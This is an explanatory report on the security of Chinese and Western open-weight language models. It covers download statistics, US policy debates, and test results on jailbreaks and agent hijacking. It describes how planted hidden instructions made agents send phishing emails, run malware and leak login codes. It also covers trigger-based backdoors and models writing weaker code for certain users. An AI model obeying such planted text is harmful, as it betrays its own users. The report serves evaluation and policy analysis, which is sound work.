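# Security Risks of Chinese and Western Open-Weight Language Models

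## What open-weight models are and how Chinese ones spread

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose developer has published the trained model files, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have led in downloads of open-weight models since the summer of 2025, and companies and governments in other countries now build products on their models. American and European developers release open-weight models too. The security debate about Chinese models is about whether they carry risks that Western ones don't, and how much of any extra risk comes from the files themselves rather than from the government their developers work under.

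### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to predict the next fragment of a text, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. During training, the developer's software gradually adjusts the weights using a large body of writing and code, and then using examples of good conduct, such as answering the question, keeping to the format, and refusing to help make a nerve agent. The finished weights carry no labels, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, so the main way to learn what a model will do is to run it.

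*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Many people call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Developers don't usually release the training data (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*), so outsiders get the model without most of the record of how it was made.

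The ChatGPT and DeepSeek apps are hosted services, meaning that a company runs the model on its own machines and receives everything users type. Self-hosting means running a downloaded copy on machines that the user owns or rents. The same model can be available both ways. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers through a programming interface on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those twelve days, using the model meant sending text to Moonshot. Since November 4, a hospital with enough hardware has been able to download the weights, disconnect its machines from the internet and run the model on patient records without sending any to Moonshot. A third company, such as an American cloud provider, can also run the Chinese weights, in which case that company receives the data.

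A company that runs a hosted service can suspend a customer, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model altogether. The publisher of a downloadable model gives up these controls. Copies run without any connection to the publisher, so they still work after the publisher deletes the original from a website, and the publisher receives no record of what users ask. Moonshot therefore cannot see the questions that the hospital, or a gang of fraudsters, puts to its model.

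### Safeguards and the ways around them

Language models can have two kinds of safeguards. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the developer trains into the weights. It is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until the tendency fades. A system-level safeguard is a filter, monitor or access rule that the operator places around the model, such as a second program that scans incoming requests or a limit on which folders the model may open. A download does not include the developer's system-level safeguards, so anyone who self-hosts the model has to supply replacements. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model."

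Refusals can also hinder security investigations. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might disguise a request for malware as part of a scene from a novel.

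Agent hijacking, by contrast, harms the agent's own user. An agent is a model with access to tools that let it read mail, browse the web or run code for its user. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as invisible text on a web page that tells it to forward the user's passwords. If the attack works, the agent follows these instructions without the user noticing.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which may be a word, a topic or a situation. For example, a bank's fraud-checking model could work correctly for years but still approve any transfer whose reference line contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to type the phrase. As of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a backdoor in an advanced AI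 system.

### The main model families

Developers release models in families, with several sizes and successive versions under one name. Alibaba's Qwen is the broadest Chinese family. Its third generation alone ranges from a model with 0.6 billion parameters (another word for weights), for small devices, to one with 235 billion, for a server room. DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more value in one day than any company had in US stock market history. Moonshot's Kimi models specialise in coding and in work as agents. GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a company with roots in Tsinghua University and some state funding. MiniMax, another startup, releases models under its own name.

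Among Western models, Meta's Llama was the default choice for a long time. Google publishes Gemma, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, and the French company Mistral has its own line. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open language models in nearly six years, and Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026.

Chinese and Western open-weight models are partly built on each other. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation, so some models released under DeepSeek's name are modified versions of Meta's Llama. By 2026 the borrowing ran mostly the other way. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*,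 a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Many of these adaptations only compress a model or convert it for a particular chip.

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. The best closed model on public sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That put Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier and Ergo about six. The order of the two open models depends somewhat on the test. In results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo's release, Kimi leads by 77.9 to 74.2 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, while Ergo leads by 65.4 to 58.6 on private tasks from Amazon's own businesses, where one would expect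 Amazon's model to do well.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Hugging Face runs the main website for open models, and its download counts are the usual measure of how widely models are used. The Chinese share of downloads depends heavily on which models are counted. Across the whole site, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Among popular newer models, the Chinese share for 2025 was 44.2% and the American share 27.9%, according to a study of the platform's data reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the year to spring 2026.

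*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) narrowed the field further, to about 1,500 mainstream language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, or about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Much of the gap between 17% and 56% probably comes from small, specialised models that software downloads automatically in huge numbers. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with over 100 billion account for only 1%. The narrower count is more relevant to a company choosing a chatbot or a coding model.

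Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT. Alibaba gives a figure of 3 billion. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as six months of downloads, while CCPIT interpreted it as the running total across all platforms, so the Hugging Face figure is safer to use.

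A second measure is the number of derivatives, the new models that people make by adapting an existing one, usually by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on, say, legal documents or Thai). Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. The Chinese share can be lower in individual countries. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base and 35.9%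 an American one.

The third measure is workload, the amount of text that models process, counted in tokens (fragments of words). OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models, publishes these counts. Among its leading open models, Chinese ones processed 72.7% of tokens in January 2026, up from under 3% fourteen months earlier. Hall reports that in August, when open and closed models were counted together, seven of the ten most used on the marketplace were Chinese and open-weight.

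Downloads, derivatives and token counts can give very different pictures of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. A software team's automatic tests may download the same small model hundreds of times a day without anyone querying it, while a bank that serves its whole staff from one copy adds a single download. Derivatives show which models developers chose to modify, but most derivatives find few users, since 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The derivative count also relies on uploaders to name the base model, and the origins of renamed copies get lost. Token counts come closest to measuring real use, but they cover only traffic that passes through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, so they miss use on the bank's private server.

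Model families rank differently depending on the measure. Qwen has far more downloads than any other family, but in January 2026 DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had the largest shares of OpenRouter's open-model traffic, at 31.1% and 27.2%. Llama had dropped out of that traffic ranking but was still the base for about one in ten new derivatives. Lambert and Brand also found that some large American models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, drew 17 to 20 times the baseline number of downloads they had set for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below its baseline. Still, the regional totals for downloads, derivatives and tokens all moved in the same direction, and an error is very unlikely to have caused that in all three. The totals don't show whether a given copy is used for a hobby or for government work, which matters much more for security than the totals do.

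Evidence that governments and companies use Chinese open-weight models is limited to scattered cases. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base of its flagship language model. Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca as clients, though this comes from its marketing. Huawei sells access to DeepSeek models through its cloud business in South Africa, so customers there use an open model hosted by a Chinese company.

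Low prices explain much of the spread of Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Licences have also loosened. Alibaba limited some sizes of its 2024 Qwen models to research, but released Qwen3 under terms that allow almost any commercial use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which cheap open models attract users, wide use speeds up improvement, and the improved models attract more users.

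### Technical and geopolitical risk

This spread has raised two kinds of concern. The first is technical risk, which comes from measurable properties of the model, its files or the way someone deploys it. For example, a travel agency's booking assistant might read a hotel review containing hidden text that gets it to send out customers' card numbers. A tester can measure how often this attack works on a given model, and the result means the same thing whether the developer is in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

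Geopolitical risk comes from the power, law or interests of the state that governs the developer. Chinese labs publish their weights with Beijing's encouragement, and Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious AI accident or a national security scare could lead the government to curb the practice quickly. If that happened, a foreign company with a product based on Qwen would keep its copy but get no newer versions, a risk it could not have discovered by examining the weights.

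Political censorship is harder to classify because it originates with a state but is present in the model's weights. Chinese rules on what a model may say inside China influence how developers choose training data and fine-tune. Anyone can measure the resulting censorship by asking the model about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and a skilled user can often train it away. A German newspaper could run such a model on its own servers, beyond the reach of any Chinese official, and still receive the official Chinese account of the killings.

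## Three views of the risk and who holds them

People who write about the security of Chinese open-weight models describe three sources of risk. Some worry about the weights, arguing that a model trained under Chinese rules may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Others think open weights from any country are risky, and they want buyers to test each model rather than judge it by its country of origin. A third group worries most about the suppliers, because customers who rely on companies under Beijing's authority are at risk even if every model is flawless. Many people hold more than one of these views, and several have a commercial or political stake in the answer.

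### Chinese weights as a distinct hazard

Two US House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results as *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, 2026. The inquiry covered the models' origins and training, how companies acquire them, and whether American businesses must choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

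In April the committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, and in July they added the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere had built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on a Moonshot base. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model. The chairmen called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases don't show how many companies use these models.

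In the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee hosts on its website, the chairmen set out five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.
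3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell Chinese labs some of their training data.
4. Beijing promotes open-weight releases in order to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they built up this way.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and their behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

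Amazon's release of Ergo eleven days later has narrowed the performance gap behind the second finding. Most of the list is about markets and Chinese policy, and only the last item is about how the models behave. The chairmen support that item partly with research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. They also cite an American frontier developer and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which both judged Z.ai's newest model to be unusually good at cyberattacks. The developer competes with Z.ai, and a model with those skills would be just as dangerous if Meta had released it.

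The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment and to DJI drones. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI's drones spread in the same way among police departments, farmers and power companies before Washington restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects the pattern to repeat. He predicts in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

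The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove than telecoms equipment because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. But although a copied model is often harder to find than a Huawei radio, it is also often cheaper to replace. DoorDash, for example, estimated that it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

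*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, makes the argument about the weights themselves more clearly. It assumes that training shapes a model's behaviour in ways its owner can't easily see. Chinese developers train on data shaped by government information controls, and Chinese law requires their models to reflect "Core Socialist Values". The resulting differences may appear only with certain users or topics, so a benchmark that never mentions the US Navy would miss any that appear only when the Navy is mentioned. Booz Allen concludes that the US government should ban models from federal systems and critical infrastructure unless they can be proven trustworthy, and that the Chinese models it tested don't meet this standard.

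Three of the four Chinese models in Booz Allen's test wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt described a US government user. The company says it has no proof that anyone intended this, and its argument doesn't depend on intent, since a flaw is exploitable whether or not someone planned it. But the only American model in the comparison was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is closed, so the experiment can't show whether an American or European open-weight model would have done better.

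The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes a narrower version of the argument in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. It considers the chance of a dormant backdoor an acceptable risk for many consumer products, but not for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

All these arguments require proof that a model is free of hidden behaviour, which nobody can provide for an American model either. Singling out Chinese models therefore requires a further premise, that their developers have more reason to hide something or face more pressure to do so. Testing the weights can't settle that, because it is a claim about a government.

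Both chairmen are Republicans, and they relied partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check. They also consulted American frontier developers, who would gain customers if companies gave up Chinese models. Booz Allen says it has invested in tools for analysing foreign models, so it would profit from the testing it recommends. Sequoia invests in American AI companies. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven, but the Chinese state owns Global Times and has its own interest in the models' success.

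### Open weights as the hazard, whatever their origin

In *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, Ben Lorica of the Gradient Flow newsletter describes a discussion with Jason Martin, a researcher at the AI security company HiddenLayer. They agree that a self-hosted model sends nothing to China by itself, and Martin saw "nothing intrinsic in the weights" that would compromise its user. The remaining dangers include tampered files and the dozens of unvetted derivatives that can appear soon after a major release, and these affect Llama and Gemma as much as Qwen and DeepSeek. Lorica concludes that a security team should check the exact copy it plans to run, whoever trained it. He considers the geopolitical worries valid but wants companies to assess them separately.

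HiddenLayer's analysis of DeepSeek-R1 found no backdoor or vulnerability specific to its country of origin. This is weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because it covers one model from January 2025 and analysts could miss a well-hidden backdoor. Booz Allen's results also give the view some support. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the exception among the four Chinese models and performed best overall, but a rule based on nationality would treat it the same as Qwen, which performed worst.

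Willison (2025) attributes the risk to secret training data. Without that data, nobody can rule out that a model will add backdoors to the code it writes, even when its weights are public. Willison was writing about Qwen, but the same applies to most Western open-weight models.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM study of downloads, argued in the Interconnects post *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that many companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own machines, although the weights can't send anything back to their creators. He later edited the post to grant that running code generated by these models is "a fair security issue". This concession is important because a model that sends nothing back can still write a flawed login page for a bank, which any attacker could then exploit.

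In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) argues mainly against bans. He says that if the United States alone banned a model, criminals could still download it elsewhere, and only law-abiding users would lose it. He also doubts that closed services are much safer in practice. Users of the chat platform Discord got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model during a tightly limited trial, and people still jailbreak hosted models.

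Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, is more worried about openness. Uren expects open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to strip, to soon match the hacking skills of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Uren still opposes an outright ban, because American companies have good reasons to use Chinese models. These models are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware, and can help investigate an attack, as Hugging Face showed.

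This side also has interests at stake. HiddenLayer sells security for AI models, so it benefits if companies keep using many models and check them all. Lambert worked on OLMo, an American open model that competes with Qwen, at the Allen Institute for AI, and admitted to being biased in its favour. He has since left the institute, but in *Interconnects* he names a "vibrant and diverse" open-model ecosystem as one of his goals. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft also oppose restrictions, as do nearly 200 startups that say they can't afford frontier models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

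Sellers of closed models have the opposite incentive. According to Uren, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that the leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic says it opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but favours measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, an article in Just Security reports. Lambert calls Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, because the company's market would be more secure if the Chinese developers it accuses lost theirs.

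### Dependence on companies under Beijing's authority

The House chairmen and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, draw different lessons from Huawei. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment would spy on its users or shut down in a war. Sharma writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. In Sharma's account, China gained power by becoming the supplier that customers had to return to. Ethiopia, for example, accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit through ZTE in 2006 to build a national phone network, and awarded large contracts without competition. It later had to split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

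The argument for AI is that a company that builds a product on an open model will want the next release, because its competitors will have it. If the model is Chinese, a firm under Beijing's authority decides whether to publish that release. Switching also becomes more expensive as a country accumulates adaptations, software tools and trained engineers around one model family. Beijing therefore gains leverage even if every model passes every test. CNAS (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says that wide adoption creates this leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

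Sharma accepts that a downloaded model differs from a Huawei switch, because users can copy it and keep it forever. Sharma also calls today's dependency shallow, since a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter can still change suppliers. DoorDash's estimate is consistent with this. The argument is therefore mainly a forecast, and it would fail if switching stayed easy.

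American regulators have already acted on similar reasoning. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, cites the ban as a precedent for restricting Chinese AI developers. The comparison is imperfect, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and takes regular updates from its maker, while a self-hosted model needs no further contact with its developer. The official also wants one set of test standards for every model, American or foreign, and thinks no Chinese model would come close to passing.

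Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser, draws on all three views. In an April 2026 article for War on the Rocks, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, he described hidden tampering with models as a problem with AI as a technology, "not about China". But he also thinks Chinese models have systematically weaker safeguards, and that hosted Chinese services expose users' data to Chinese intelligence. He sees the "deeper strategic problem" as economic, because free Chinese models, if good enough, could erode the value of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. This would hurt those companies and perhaps American power, but it would not make a hospital running Qwen less secure.

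Fedasiuk prefers security standards to blanket bans. He considers a ban unenforceable because dozens of websites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. A broad ban could also catch thousands of derivatives made by developers with no connection to Chinese intelligence. He would require models on American cloud services to meet minimum scores in safety tests, and AI providers to disclose where they process users' data. He expects the minimum scores to exclude many Chinese models. For a company that rents its models from Amazon, this could have much the same effect as a ban, although an excluded model could return if its scores improved enough.

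Outside the United States, worries about dependence may extend beyond China. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, advises the country to avoid lock-in to either American or Chinese models. Fedasiuk and the Just Security article are concerned with American advantage, and the article openly calls for Washington to damage China's AI developers. Sharma has a less obvious stake but also wants the United States to compete harder for developing countries' business.

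### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on these questions:

1. Do jailbreaks and agent hijacking work more often on Chinese models than on Western open-weight models of similar age and ability? If results vary as much between versions as between countries, nationality is a poor guide.
2. How far does political censorship extend beyond topics such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, and can users remove it?
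3. Do Chinese models write weaker code for customers Beijing opposes, and do Western open-weight models show similar effects with other customers?
4. Could a developer hide a backdoor that a careful buyer wouldn't find, and is a Chinese developer more likely to try?
5. Do Chinese releases give criminals abilities that they couldn't get from Western open-weight models or by jailbreaking closed services?
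6. How much of the danger comes from the weights, and how much from sending data to a hosted service or running a renamed copy of unknown origin?
7. What can Beijing make a developer do, and how expensive would it be for foreign users to switch?
8. Can a buyer assess a model's test results separately from the government its developer answers to, or could that government influence the model in ways the tests miss?

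## Whether Chinese models are easier to jailbreak or hijack

In US government tests in 2025, jailbreaks and agent hijacking succeeded far more often against DeepSeek's models than against the American models tested. Some Chinese models released since then resist known attacks about as well as the best American models, while others are still weak. Tests limited to open-weight models show larger differences between developers than between countries, and a Western model has sometimes performed worst. Much of the evidence that Chinese models are especially vulnerable compares a downloaded model without added filters to a closed American service that has them.

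### DeepSeek's results in 2025

Researchers at Cisco and its subsidiary Robust Intelligence tested DeepSeek R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. They used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their goal) was 100% for R1 and 26% for OpenAI's closed o1-preview model, according to Fortune (2025).

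On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, published a larger study. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the others covered security and whether the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

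For the jailbreak test, CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI ran the hijacking test in a simulated environment, where agents based on R1-0528 followed the planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away their users' login credentials.

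A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. Press accounts of the full report give a few of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. These rates are for single attacker goals and for models other than R1-0528, so they can differ from the twelvefold average without contradicting it.

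The jailbreak figures are harder to reconcile. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. CAISI's figure for R1-0528 is 94%, just below Ticong's DeepSeek range, so the two accounts probably use different sets of requests or different scoring. CAISI's own numbers are better to cite, but both accounts show a very large gap between DeepSeek and the American models.

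The result for gpt-oss would be the best evidence on whether national origin matters, since it is the only American model in the evaluation that anyone can download, but CAISI's 8% figure combines the American models. If gpt-oss was one of the models behind Ticong's range, it answered no more than 12% of the jailbroken requests. That would mean training alone can make an open-weight model resist attacks that DeepSeek's models failed to resist. The hijacking figure is less helpful here because CAISI compares DeepSeek with "frontier" American models, which may not include gpt-oss.

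CAISI evaluated only one foreign developer, DeepSeek, so the results are strong evidence about DeepSeek in 2025 but weak evidence about Alibaba or Moonshot. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless presented the evaluation as showing why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### Stronger results for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than one would expect from DeepSeek's record.

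CAISI tested hijacking on a private benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attack. The testers used 31 publicly known attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each model and each of the twelve combinations of task and hiding place, they used practice scenarios to find the most effective attack, then ran it on new scenarios. Each model therefore faced the public attacks to which it was most vulnerable, and none of these ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

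This could mean that the model is robust in general or only that it resists attacks its developer already knew about. CAISI had run into this problem earlier with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the older attacks well but was far more vulnerable to new ones that testers developed for it. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, trying one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was narrow, covering one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs.

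The other open-weight models CAISI lists in its security tests are DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, both Chinese. GLM-5.2's lead over "other open weight models" therefore doesn't show how it compares with Gemma or Nemotron.

To test jailbreaks, CAISI wrote 30 cyberattack requests, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. It gave them to each model directly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal often gained little. GLM-5.2 did far better than the Chinese open-weight model that answered 94% of jailbroken requests in the 2025 evaluation, but the two evaluations used different requests, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

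GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how openly malicious a request was. CAISI also gave it ten tasks in which it had to act as an agent and develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it refused none of them. Later in July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations either, but reported no jailbreak or hijacking rates.

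GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, with or without a jailbreak, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The benchmark measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so it can't show how useful they would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

CAISI has published little else about the safeguards of recent Chinese models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and found the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The findings it lists for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cover capability, political narratives and adoption, but not jailbreaks or hijacking. CAISI has published security results for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 only as comparisons for GLM-5.2, and both appeared less robust than GLM-5.2.

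Safeguards vary among Chinese models. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and most jailbroken cyber requests. The Just Security article by a former State Department official cites the DeepSeek result and calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", a description that fits DeepSeek but not GLM-5.2.

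### Open models from both sides

In November 2025, Cisco published another study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), of eight open-weight models, three Chinese, four American and one French. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from a private collection. They then attacked the models in longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to each reply. The attacks in these conversations covered 96 malicious goals and used five strategies.

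| Model | Developer's country | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | United States | 6.35% | 39.66% |
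| Gemma 3 1B | United States | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Western models had both the highest and lowest rates, on single prompts and in conversations. Mistral Large 2 did worst on both. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied for best on single prompts, and Google's small Gemma model did best in conversations. Mistral was also the most vulnerable to each of the five conversational strategies, and Gemma the least.

On single prompts, the three Chinese models average 12.7% and the five Western ones 13.3%. In conversations, the Chinese average is higher, at 71% against 60%. That gap of about 11 points is much smaller than the gaps within each group, which reach 38 points between the Chinese models Qwen and GLM and 67 between the Western models Mistral and Gemma. With so few models, replacing one could change which group has the higher average.

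The study has weaknesses that affect all eight models. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both to carry out the conversational attacks and to judge whether they succeeded, and they warn that the results may include false positives and negatives. They report 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 goals and five strategies would make 480 for each model, so 499 is probably the figure for each model. Cisco sells the product that ran the tests and recommends that companies buy security tools of this kind. It therefore has a reason to make every model look vulnerable, but no obvious reason to favour one country.

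All eight models are now at least a year old. A July 2026 test compared newer ones, though with much smaller samples. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the security firm Superagent to test Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that on established public benchmarks, Kimi, Nemotron and Claude scored within 1.4 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and DeepSeek was about 15 points behind. Superagent then had another AI agent search for new weaknesses in each model.

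| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Successful hijackings | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 15 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 40 of 63 |

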